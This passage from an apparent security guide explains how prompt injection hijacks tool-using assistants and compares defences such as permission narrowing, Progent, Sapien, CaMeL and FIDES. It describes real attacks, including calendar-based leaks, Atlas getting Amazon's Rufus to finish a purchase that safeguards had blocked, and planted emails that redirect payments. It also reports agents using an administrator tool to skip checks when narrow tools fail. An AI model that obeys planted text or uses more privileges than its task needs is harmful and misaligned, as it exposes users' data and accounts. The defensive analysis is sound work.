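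Most of these leaks needed several abilities at once. Willison had named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to outside content, and a way to send data out. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the outside content that make the assistant send them private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

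EchoLeak fits the pattern exactly, with internal documents, an outsider's email and an image address. In Miggo's attack, the calendar supplied all three parts, since it held the private meetings, accepted the attacker's invitation and displayed the new event to other people. A user who grants one permission may therefore have granted the whole trifecta.

The trifecta gives a quick way to count how data could leak from the household assistant. It has four private sources: mail, files, contacts and the calendar. It also has three outward channels: outgoing mail, calendar events that others can see, and links. Any source can leak through any channel, so

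leak paths = private sources × outward channels = 4 × 3 = 12

Researchers have demonstrated three of the 12 paths on Gemini. Nassi and colleagues sent meeting titles and an email's subject line out through links, and Miggo sent meeting summaries out through a calendar event. Because the number of paths is the number of sources times the number of channels, one new feature can add several paths. If the chat window starts to load images from any address, the assistant has a fourth channel and 16 paths. If it also saves private notes about the user, it has five sources and 20 paths.

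The count is better as a checklist than as a measure of risk, because it weighs all paths equally and some leaks do more harm than others. The user can lose an account if a login code leaks, but a leaked dentist appointment probably does no harm. For each path, a reviewer can ask whether data from that source could leave by that channel, and whether it would matter.

The larger omission is harm that doesn't involve leaking data. An attacker who wants to open the windows, delete rented servers or cancel the day's meetings needs the assistant to read outside content and have a tool for the action, but doesn't need private data or an outward channel. An assistant with no leak paths could therefore still let a stranger do any of these things.

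Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, covers more of these cases. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, which normally means that a person approves its actions.

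Opening a window after reading an invitation involves all three properties if someone has classed the window controls as a sensitive system. This morning's request also involves all three, because the inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, and entering the dentist appointment changes the calendar. Read strictly, the rule requires a check by the user or by some other reliable means even for this small job.

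The rule depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. A user might reasonably decide that the lights don't, and the rule would then let an assistant that reads outside content switch them on and off without supervision. Misuse of the lights would be a nuisance for most people, but it could be much worse for someone whose former partner wants to frighten them. An assistant with its own mail account and no private data would also satisfy the rule, although a web page could make it send phishing emails. These would harm the recipients, whom the assistant's owner may not have considered.

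Memory also complicates the rule, because the rule counts properties within one session and a poisoned note takes effect in later ones. If the designer treats saved notes as the user's own words, a later session appears to contain no outside content, and the agent seems to have only two properties. The rule works only if notes taken from outside content are still counted as outside content.

Neither the trifecta nor the rule works if the designer applies it only to the assistant and leaves out other systems the assistant can use. In another of Zenity's tests, Atlas put a tablet in the cart of a logged-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. Gulf News reports that the researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to finish the order, and that Rufus did so without any planted instructions. A designer who assessed Atlas alone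 would have concluded that it could not buy anything.

Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a longer chain. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. A malicious browser extension could use it to run code on that computer, or on a different one where the user had signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design. In the inventory, any other assistant that a tool can instruct therefore belongs in the "can reach" column, along with everything that assistant can do.

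### Rating the harm

Even a modest assistant can cause many kinds of harm, so the list has to be prioritized. Nassi and colleagues rated the threats on their list with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They assigned each threat an impact and a likelihood, then looked up the combination in a table to get its risk rating.

Impact has five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. The researchers rate a threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately and keep the highest rating. A loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical. Operational damage depends on how hard it is to reverse, so a deleted meeting is minor and a stolen account is critical. For privacy, revealing which town the user is in is moderate, leaking their calendar events is severe, and leaking emails, passwords or live video is critical.

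Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The researchers gave almost every attack on Gemini the same scores. They then rescored the attacks, assuming Google had deployed a set of defences they recommend.

| Factor | What earns a 3 | Attack on Gemini | With the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 | 1: a cluster of GPUs |
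| Expertise | Minor knowledge of computers | 2: a computing degree | 1: doctoral-level AI skills |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Nothing that isn't public | 2: the victim's email address | 0: details of how the defences work |
| Preparation time | Under a day | 3 | 0: several months |
| User interaction | None | 2: something users do often | 2 |

(GPUs are the processors on which developers train and run AI models.) The averages are

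without the defences: (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

with the defences: (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". Phishing is the exception among the attacks on Gemini. The victim also has to type in their details, which lowers the last factor to 0 and the average to 2.17, which is "likely".

An attack that opens the user's windows shows how the ratings combine. The researchers rate the financial damage as negligible and the operational damage as minor, since the user can close the windows again. They rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar might get in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is critical because it takes the highest of the four ratings. Since the attack is also very likely, the risk is critical. The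 defences leave the impact unchanged but make the attack unlikely, which lowers the risk to medium.

The impact is the highest of the four ratings, so lowering the safety rating because the demonstration raised only shutters would not change it. The privacy rating alone keeps the impact at critical. If a reader rated privacy as severe instead, the risk would be "very high" without the defences and would remain medium with them.

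### How far to trust the ratings

The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the ratings in its own list put the figure at 71%, or 10 of 14. It rates four threats as critical: video streaming, opening the windows, leaking emails and the worm. It rates leaking meetings and phishing as very high, and abusive content, the boiler, the lights and finding the user's location as high.

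The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its results table splits video streaming into two entries, one for each assistant the researchers attacked, and counting both would give 11 of 15, or 73%. Leaving out the three threats for which the paper describes no experiment of its own would give 8 of 11, also 73%. The gap is too small to matter for any decision. The percentage is a share of the threats the researchers chose to list, not the chance that a Gemini user will come to harm, and it would change if they had split the home devices further or merged the two kinds of data leak.

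The lower score with defences matters more, since a vendor could use it to argue that a powerful permission has become acceptable. That score is just below a boundary: one more point on any factor would raise the average to 8/6, or 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely", and the window attack would again be a high risk. The score would gain that point if an attacker needed three weeks instead of several months.

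The researchers assumed that attackers would need months and a cluster of GPUs, but they didn't build the defended system and attack it to check. Their assumption fits poorly with the paper's aim of refuting the belief that attacks on such assistants take expensive hardware and specialist skills. If a laptop and a day's work were still enough, and the other four factors kept their defended scores, the average would be (3 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.0. That score counts as "likely" and would make the window attack a very high risk.

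Real attacks on defended products give some reason to doubt the assumption. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with a message written in ordinary business language. Google was running a separate model to detect planted instructions when Miggo's invitation got through, according to Dataconomy. Neither product had the full set of defences the researchers propose, so these cases don't refute the lower score, but they show that careful wording can be enough to defeat a classifier.

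The lower score is also the same for every class of threat, although the defences differ. The paper lists five defences against an attack that launches another agent or app, but only one against misuse of a single agent's tools, which is to ask the user before the agent runs a second tool in the same step. An attacker can get past that without large amounts of computing power if the user approves the request without reading it properly.

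Rating an attack by its preparation time can also be misleading. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more victims just by sending the invitation to more people. Even if the first attacker needs months to find a way past the defences, anyone who copies the method can prepare an attack in a day.

The impact ratings depend less on guesses about attackers, but they can miss a use of a tool that nobody has thought of yet. Nassi and colleagues rated adding calendar events as minor, with negligible damage to privacy, because they pictured the user turning up to a meeting that didn't exist. Miggo later used the same ability to leak private meetings, which is severe on Nassi and colleagues' scale and raises the threat from medium to very high risk. A rating based on the four inventory questions would probably have caught this, because the "can reach" column lists everyone who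 can see the event.

Someone deciding on permissions can use the method more safely by rating each tool's impact as if the hijack had already succeeded, and using likelihood only to choose between tools with similar impacts. In the household assistant, sending mail and opening links would rate as critical because both can carry private messages to an attacker. Moving the windows would also be critical. Creating events would be severe if other people can see the calendar, and worse if the assistant can copy an email into an event. Controlling the boiler and the lights would be moderate. The user may want to change some of these ratings. A boiler matters more in a home with a small child, and someone who rents servers for a living would give the top rating to a browser that can delete them.

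## Cutting permissions down to the task

This morning's request needs none of the household assistant's most dangerous permissions, so the user loses nothing today by switching off outgoing mail, links and the window controls. If the user wants help answering an email tomorrow, switching outgoing mail back on would restore the old risk in full. Narrower options include letting the assistant write a draft, or reply only to people the user has named.

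### Six ways to narrow a permission

The table lists the choices in the order a designer would usually make them, with a setting for the morning's request.

| Choice | Setting | What it prevents | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mail and calendar only | Any use of files, links, the boiler or the windows | A later request may need a missing tool |
| Operations | Read mail, create events | Sending and deleting mail, changing existing events | The user sends and tidies up by hand |
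| Resources | Unread messages, one private calendar | Searches of old mail, entries that other people can see | The assistant can't look up last year's appointment |
| Arguments | No guests | Private text leaving in an invitation | The user invites people by hand |
| Number of calls | One new event | A week full of fake appointments | A second appointment needs a second request |
| Duration | Until the summary is finished | Planted text that waits for the user's next message | The assistant can't carry on later by itself |

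Removing whole tools blocks many attacks and takes little work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and bank accounts and plants instructions in what they read. The study derived a plan from each user's request alone and checked every tool call against it, which cut the attacks' success by about 93%. However, at least 15% of the ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan left out, and a user who runs into that every week may well turn every tool back on. The attacks in the test also came from runs of an older agent that was easy to steer. In a small pilot without any defence, an agent followed the planted text in none of 20 runs.

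A list of permitted tools gives much less protection when the attacker wants to use the same tool as the user. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two benchmarks, assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent. On AgentDojo, the list ruled out 83–87% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote it. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the researchers chose attacks that misuse the task's own tools, and the list ruled out only 32%.

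An assistant that can write drafts but not send them is nearly as useful as one that can do both, and the user gets a chance to read each message. Limits on recipients are only partly effective, because an approved recipient can still receive money or information they shouldn't get. In tests for *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, planted text diverted payments to payees the user already had. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and the written policy didn't forbid it.

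Limits on calls and time are the weakest restrictions when used alone. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a bill-payment permission that expires after 30 seconds, covers one payment, and is available only after the agent has obtained permission to check the balance. The paper also tests a version with only an expiry time and a call limit. That version let eight calls through before the allowance ran out, since neither limit distinguishes the user's calls from the attacker's. Even a low call limit may not prevent harm, because an attacker who wants a login code needs only one email.

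Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao add a rule that lets a designer forbid an agent from holding two particular permissions at the same time. If those permissions are reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders, the rule breaks up Willison's trifecta even when one task needs the first permission and another task needs the second.

### Where software can refuse a call

Writing "never send email" in an assistant's instructions doesn't remove its permission to send email. The model can still produce the call, and the host will still execute it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested how well four models manage their own privileges, attacking each with 500 carefully written cases. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79% of the time against agents that planned first, which is still far too often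 to rely on a model to restrict itself.

Software can refuse a call in three places: at the service, in the operating system, or in a checker between the model and its tools.

When a user connects an assistant to a mail service, the service issues an access token, a credential with a list of scopes. Each scope is a kind of request that the service will accept from whoever holds the token. The service enforces these limits even if the host is badly written, but the scopes are often too coarse. Gmail's read-only scope for outside applications covers the whole mailbox, so an assistant that needs one message from the dentist can also read login codes. Gmail's scope for managing drafts also permits sending, so a token can't allow an assistant to write drafts without also letting it send them. Google Calendar's scope for editing events likewise lets the holder add guests. Google Calendar also has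 a much narrower scope that shows only when the user is free or busy. An assistant checking for clashes could use that scope and never see event titles, which may contain private information or text planted by an attacker.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, it specifies how a tool server checks a token but sets no standard for limiting a single call's arguments or dangerous combinations of permissions.

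The operating system can stop an app from reading notifications or using the camera, whatever the app's developer intended. But it checks only which app is making the request. It can't determine whether the assistant is trying to open Zoom because of the user's instructions or because of instructions in an invitation.

A policy checker sits between the model and its tools and checks the arguments of each call, so it can allow a calendar event without guests and block the same event if it has guests. It protects only the calls that pass through it. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) offer their checker as a proxy that users can put in front of an existing assistant, but they warn that the proxy misses calls to any tool built into the assistant.

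A checker also needs tools that are narrow enough for it to judge each call. The arguments of a payment tool show who gets the money and how much. When a tool runs any program the model writes, the only argument is the program itself, and a simple rule isn't enough to determine what that program will do. Tiffany and colleagues disabled such a tool in their tests, for agents both with and without their defence, although a few tasks would have used it. A logged-in browser may pose a similar problem, because a click can do almost anything.

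### Agents that reach for the broader tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant with both a narrow tool and a broad one uses the narrow one when no attacker is involved. Its opening example is a question about the user's calendar, which the assistant can answer with either a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including mail and files.

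The researchers built 544 scenarios in eight fields, such as healthcare, databases and education. Each scenario had six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and then human reviewers, checked that every tool could do the job alone. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models under test. The first call to each lower-privileged tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second try would have worked. The agent had five turns, and they counted how often it used a higher-privileged tool before trying all the lower-privileged ones.

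Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 65%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privileged tool in only five scenarios, but used one in another 48 after trying one or two of the others. In one scenario, the user asked a small Qwen model to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment service was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that skipped the normal checks.

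The rates probably overstate how often this happens in daily use, since the narrow tools always failed at first and the broad ones always worked. The tools were also simulated. The comparison between models is more useful, and so is the finding that ordinary safety training doesn't fix the problem. When Yang and colleagues tried a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 42% to 7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%.

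Telling the models to prefer lower privileges helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% of scenarios. Because the problem remains even after training, a designer who doesn't want the assistant to use the workspace tool should remove it. Removing it makes little difference when the calendar tool is reliable, but when that tool fails, the user sees an error message and has to try again.

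### Policies written for one task

A fixed policy has to serve every request a user might make, so an assistant that must sometimes send mail is allowed to send it even while summarising the inbox. Progent avoids this by giving each request its own policy.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a particular recipient or a maximum amount. The checker applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try something else. For the morning's request, the policy could allow reading the inbox and creating an event with an empty guest list.

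A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the assistant has read any outside content. But some requests don't contain enough detail to settle the policy at that point. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the policy has to change once the assistant has read the email, and the model that revises it may then also read text an attacker planted.

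Shi and colleagues deal with this by treating tighter and looser policies differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks this without using a language model. Narrowings take effect at once. If the dentist's email gives the time as ten o'clock, the new policy can fix the event at ten. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a rule set in advance. A planted email might fool the model into adding permission to send mail, but the solver would notice the addition.

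Users and organisations can also write standing rules that the model's policies can't override. A household could forbid any call that opens the windows, and no request or email would change that.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, without any later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a user who reviewed every expansion would have had few to read.

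The 1.0% result comes from a test in which the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver could still detect an expansion, but nothing stopped it from taking effect. The result therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised policies against these attacks, and is little evidence about the guarantee. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on the grounds that hostile text may lead an update to loosen the limits, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The solver addresses the first objection only if someone is willing to reject the expansions it detects.

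Other researchers have confirmed the security result more clearly than the claim about usefulness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with handwritten policies on AgentDojo and reported no successful attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it with policies written by GPT-4o, and the agent completed 68% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with about 81% for an agent without a defence. The policies often allowed only the argument values that GPT-4o had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. The exact gap is uncertain because the comparison comes from a single run by the makers of a rival system, but it is plausible that a model would write policies that are too narrow.

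Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own system, AgentCap, lost three percentage points on the same test and let through 5.1% of attacks. With GPT-5.4 it lost seven points and let through none. But they wrote its policies themselves after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, and a developer of a general assistant doesn't know in advance what people will ask. The handwritten policies also contained an error. A program that checks them found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other.

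### Policies that follow the task

Progent has difficulty partly because it checks each call separately. Tiffany and colleagues, most of them at Google, give the example of a user who wants to refund whoever sent them money last week. When the task begins, the assistant has neither the name nor the amount. A policy that applies only to single calls must either allow payments to anyone or be rewritten after the assistant has read the transactions.

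Their system, Sapien, describes the whole sequence in advance and lets a later step refer to what an earlier one returned. The agent must list the transactions first, and may then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount received. For the dentist appointment, a policy in Sapien's notation might look like this:

```
(read_email@emails)* . create_event(guests=[], start=PREDICATE(time_in_dentist_email))
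```

The star allows any number of emails, and `@emails` saves their contents. The dot means "and then". The assistant can then create one event with no guests, and a short piece of code checks that the event's start time appears in a message from the dentist's address. Text planted in a newsletter can't change the time or add a second event, even if it completely controls the assistant.

A language model writes this policy too. It normally receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an outsider cannot influence it. The exception is a request that tells the assistant to follow outside content, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien then leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the assistant has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore obtain new permissions, but they could have done so anyway by adding a task.

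Tiffany and colleagues assumed that a model would always fall for planted text, rather than counting how often it did, and checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This makes their figures harder to compare with Progent's, but more useful to someone who wants to know what happens after the model fails. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks they ruled out 65%, twice as many as a list of permitted tools did.

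Depending on the model, agents with Sapien finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without it. Some policies failed because they expected data in the wrong form, such as the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

Time is a bigger problem. The average AgentDojo task took between 66 and 144 seconds with Sapien, compared with 12 to 62 without it. The model spent most of the extra time writing the policy. Users might accept that delay for an inbox summary, but they won't for turning on the lights, so a fixed rule makes more sense for such simple commands.

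Over 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of some text. A policy can require the assistant to send exactly one email to Alice, but code can't determine whether the email is a fair summary of a document. Sapien can use another language model to judge this, but planted text might fool that model too. Vague requests are another weakness. "Handle my inbox" produces a broad policy, and "reply to Bob" allows a reply to either Bob if two people with that name have written.

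### The household assistant after the cuts

The assistant began with 12 paths by which private data could leak: four private sources times three outward channels. Suppose that it can now write drafts but not send them, create events without guests on a calendar that only the user can see, and open no links. Then

automatic leak paths = 4 sources × 0 channels = 0

The designer has closed the ways out and left the sources alone, so the assistant can still read everything it needs for the summary.

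The zero depends on how the limits are set up. An assistant that can't invite guests to events can still expose data through a calendar that colleagues or relatives can see, as the leak Miggo found in Gemini shows. The chat window must not load images from outside addresses. A Gmail token that allows drafting also allows sending, so software around the model has to block every call to send.

Cutting these permissions stops the assistant from leaking data on its own, but the user can still complete a leak by mistake. Planted text could make the assistant put a private detail into a draft, which the user might send without reading to the end. It could also make the assistant add a link to the summary with private data in its address, and clicking the link would send the data out.

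Even without leaking anything, a planted email can still make the assistant falsify the summary or add a fake appointment. It can also make the assistant move the real appointment, unless the policy checks the time against the dentist's email. If the assistant has the tools, it can be made to save a note for the attacker or delete mail. In the *NOMOS* tests, one agent carried out deletions for the attacker in nine cases.

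Home devices are the largest remaining danger if the user leaves them connected. A separate policy for each request helps a lot, because neither asking for the week's meetings nor saying "thank you" is a reason to let the assistant control the windows. The attack that used Gemini to control windows relied on the assistant having the same permissions whatever the user had just said.

### What users can change themselves

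Few users will write a policy, but most have a settings page. It usually offers the first choice, whether to connect a product at all, and sometimes the second. These settings are still worth using, since a user who controls the boiler by hand loses very little by disconnecting it from the assistant.

Notification access is a good permission to remove, since Google has already had to patch one attack on Gemini that came through notifications. Android users can turn it off for an app in the phone's settings. The assistant can then no longer read new messages aloud or answer them, which matters to people who drive a lot or can't easily see the screen.

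Users can also get finer control than the settings offer by changing what they connect. A separate calendar that nobody else can see gives the assistant somewhere safe to write. A browser profile with no saved logins lets it look things up without reaching the user's accounts. This takes some extra work, since the user has to copy appointments to the family calendar or log in again to make a purchase.

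Withdrawing a permission limits what the assistant can do afterwards, but it doesn't recover data that has already leaked. Notes the assistant saved from an attacker's email may also remain in its memory.

### Rival assistants on Android

On a phone, the operating system's maker also decides which assistants can have a permission. The European Union has begun to regulate this through its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. Google must give other developers free and effective access to hardware and software features controlled by Android, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision on how Google must do this for 11 features relevant to AI services. Such proceedings carry no fines because they specify measures without judging whether the company has broken the law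 (European Commission, 2026).

The European Commission wants competing assistants to be able to carry out tasks in the user's apps. Its April announcement of the draft measures, *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android*, mentions sending an email through the user's preferred app, ordering food and sharing a photo, and says that Google largely keeps these abilities for itself. Digital Watch's *EU Commission reviews Android DMA rules on interoperability* reports that the draft also covered how a user calls up an assistant and what the assistant can learn about the user's situation.

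The argument for opening Android is about competition. Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from a Brussels think tank, called the draft well targeted. Bruegel argues that most people carry only one phone, so a company without full access to that phone can't serve them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, hoped the measures would lead to "emerging alternatives" to Google's services, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026).

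The argument for caution is that these features are more dangerous together. An assistant that can both read what is on the phone and act in other apps has the access that the attackers of Gemini used, and each new assistant with that access is another that can be hijacked. The final decision makes some allowance for this concern. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 12 features (the Commission counts 11) and reports that five are restricted to developers who pass a certification scheme run by Google. It objects that this gives back to Google some of the discretion that the draft had taken away.

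Both concerns are reasonable, and certification could serve either security or Google's market position, depending on what it tests. Checking that developers are honest would do little against hijacking, since Google's own assistant was hijacked. Requiring software outside the model to limit each call would do more, and an independent body could apply that requirement to Gemini as well.

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

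## Keeping outside content from steering the tools

Suppose the morning's request also involves a registration form that the dentist's practice has asked for. The user tells the assistant to enter the appointment and send the form to the address in the practice's email, so the assistant now needs permission to send mail. An attacker who wants the form can send a second email that appears to come from the practice and gives a different address. The assistant then makes the tool call the user asked for, but sends the form to the wrong recipient.

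A list of permitted tools can't stop an attacker who misuses a tool on the list. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, and the attacker keeps the tool and the amount the same but changes the account. In 85 of the 609 pairings of task and attack that the paper takes from AgentDojo, the attacker can use the same tool as the user.

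An attacker who can't choose an email's recipient may still be able to control its text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks the user's colleague to approve a security-sensitive action. Limiting outgoing mail to people in the same organisation wouldn't stop this attack, because the target is a colleague.

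To catch either attack, software has to know where an argument came from as well as what it contains.

### Withdrawing tools after reading

The simplest design gives each conversation a flag that starts as "trusted". When a tool returns anything an outsider could have written, the host switches the flag to "untrusted" and from then on refuses every call that could do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the underlying principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Nassi and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind for Gemini's orchestrator, and it would have stopped the attack on the windows.

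It would also stop the dentist request. The time and address are in an email, and once the assistant has read that email, it can no longer create an event or send a form.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured how much work a rule of this kind blocks. When they ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded without the rule and none succeeded with it. But even when nobody was attacking, the rule cut the share of office tasks the agent finished from 75% to 37%, and the share of Slack chat tasks from 93% to 20%. Travel tasks did not suffer, because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read outside content, as long as no private data leaked.

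The rule suits an assistant whose tasks can be fully separated. Commands for the lights and the boiler, for example, can run in their own conversation, which never loads mail or calendar entries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a stricter design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model turns the user's words into a command from a fixed list and never receives the tool's output. This is enough for a request like "Turn on the hall light", and no email can affect it.

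### Fixing the plan before reading

An assistant can keep its tools if it decides how to use them before it reads any outside content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute. For example, when a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant commits to two calls, first to read the calendar and then to email the boss. Text planted in a meeting title can't add a third call or change the address, which came from the user, but it can still change the body of the email.

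For the dentist request, the plan would be to find the practice's email, create one event and send one form. Planted text couldn't make the assistant open a window or delete a message. But the plan takes the address from the email, so planted text could still supply a wrong one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, also finds that an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan but can make an answer wrong, which the plan then uses.

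The plan also has to stay fixed, or planted text can take effect when the user sends the next message, as it did in the Gemini attack. Protecting the whole conversation requires keeping all outside content away from the planning model.

### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, revisits a two-model design he had proposed two years earlier. The planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given outside content. A separate reading model, which has no tools, processes that content. When the planning model needs a summary of an email, the reading model writes one, and the host stores it under a name such as `$summary1`. The planning model can then have the host display `$summary1` without receiving the text itself.

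A variant gives each document its own reading model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and can answer only yes or no, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice. An inbox summary could work similarly, with one model for each message, so a newsletter could distort only its own entry.

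Willison's design does not protect the registration form. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind with pointing out the flaw. In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to find the address, so instructions planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model passes the address on without seeing it, which protects the planning model from being hijacked but also prevents it from noticing a suspicious address.

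### CaMeL step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close this gap. Despite the name, its capabilities are tags attached to data, and they differ from the access tokens that Hardy proposed. The tags record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. For the dentist request, CaMeL might produce a program like this one:

```
email   = search_mail("dentist registration form")
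time    = ask_reader("When is the appointment?", email, type=datetime)
address = ask_reader("Where should the form go?", email, type=email_address)
form    = get_file("registration_form.pdf")
create_event(start=time, guests=[])
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=form)
```

Suppose that the search returns the attacker's email instead of the real one.

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone, in a restricted form of Python. The attacker's email has no influence on it.
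2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it as coming from an outside sender.
3. The reading model extracts the time and the address. The interpreter insists that the second answer has the form of an email address, which the attacker's address does.
4. The interpreter tags both answers with the origin of the email, because it derived them from the email.
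5. Before each call, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool. The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient. This address came from an outside sender and isn't among those the user has approved, so the interpreter holds the message and asks the user.

The attacker can control everything the reading model writes, including the address, but cannot change the address's tag.

If the real practice isn't among the approved contacts, its address gets the same tag, and the interpreter holds that message too. The tags only mark which addresses somebody needs to check, not which are genuine. The policy for the calendar entry would probably be more permissive, because an event without guests on a private calendar leaks nothing. But if the designer lets an outside email set the event's time, the attacker could move the appointment.

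Willison also points out a privacy benefit. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer might handle it. The company that runs the planning model would then never receive the user's mail.

### The general rule

CaMeL is an example of information-flow control, which security researchers developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs. Costa and colleagues set out the rule for agents. Every piece of data carries two labels. One is its integrity, trusted or untrusted, and the other is the set of people allowed to read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

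integrity(x, y) = untrusted, if x or y is untrusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A tool call passes if it meets two conditions:

- the sources that shaped the choice of tool and its sensitive arguments are trusted enough for that tool;
- R ⊆ readers(data), where R is everyone who will be able to see what the call sends.

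What counts as "trusted enough" depends on the tool. For a tool that sends messages, a designer might require a trusted recipient but allow text that draws on a web search. The second condition applies to shared calendars as well as email. In the leak that Miggo found, R would have included the attacker, who had no right to read about the user's meetings.

Applied strictly, the second condition would also stop the user from sending a private form to anyone new. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can relax it when the whole call comes from trusted sources, because the user presumably meant to release the data. For example, the assistant can send the form if the user types the practice's address into the request. With the second condition alone, an attacker could still steer the assistant, but could only make it send data to people already allowed to see it.

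### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built on this rule, plans one call at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted data stays visible, so the model has more information to plan with. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both CaMeL and FIDES as forms of the two-model pattern. This pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context, so the checker can permit more of the planner's later calls.

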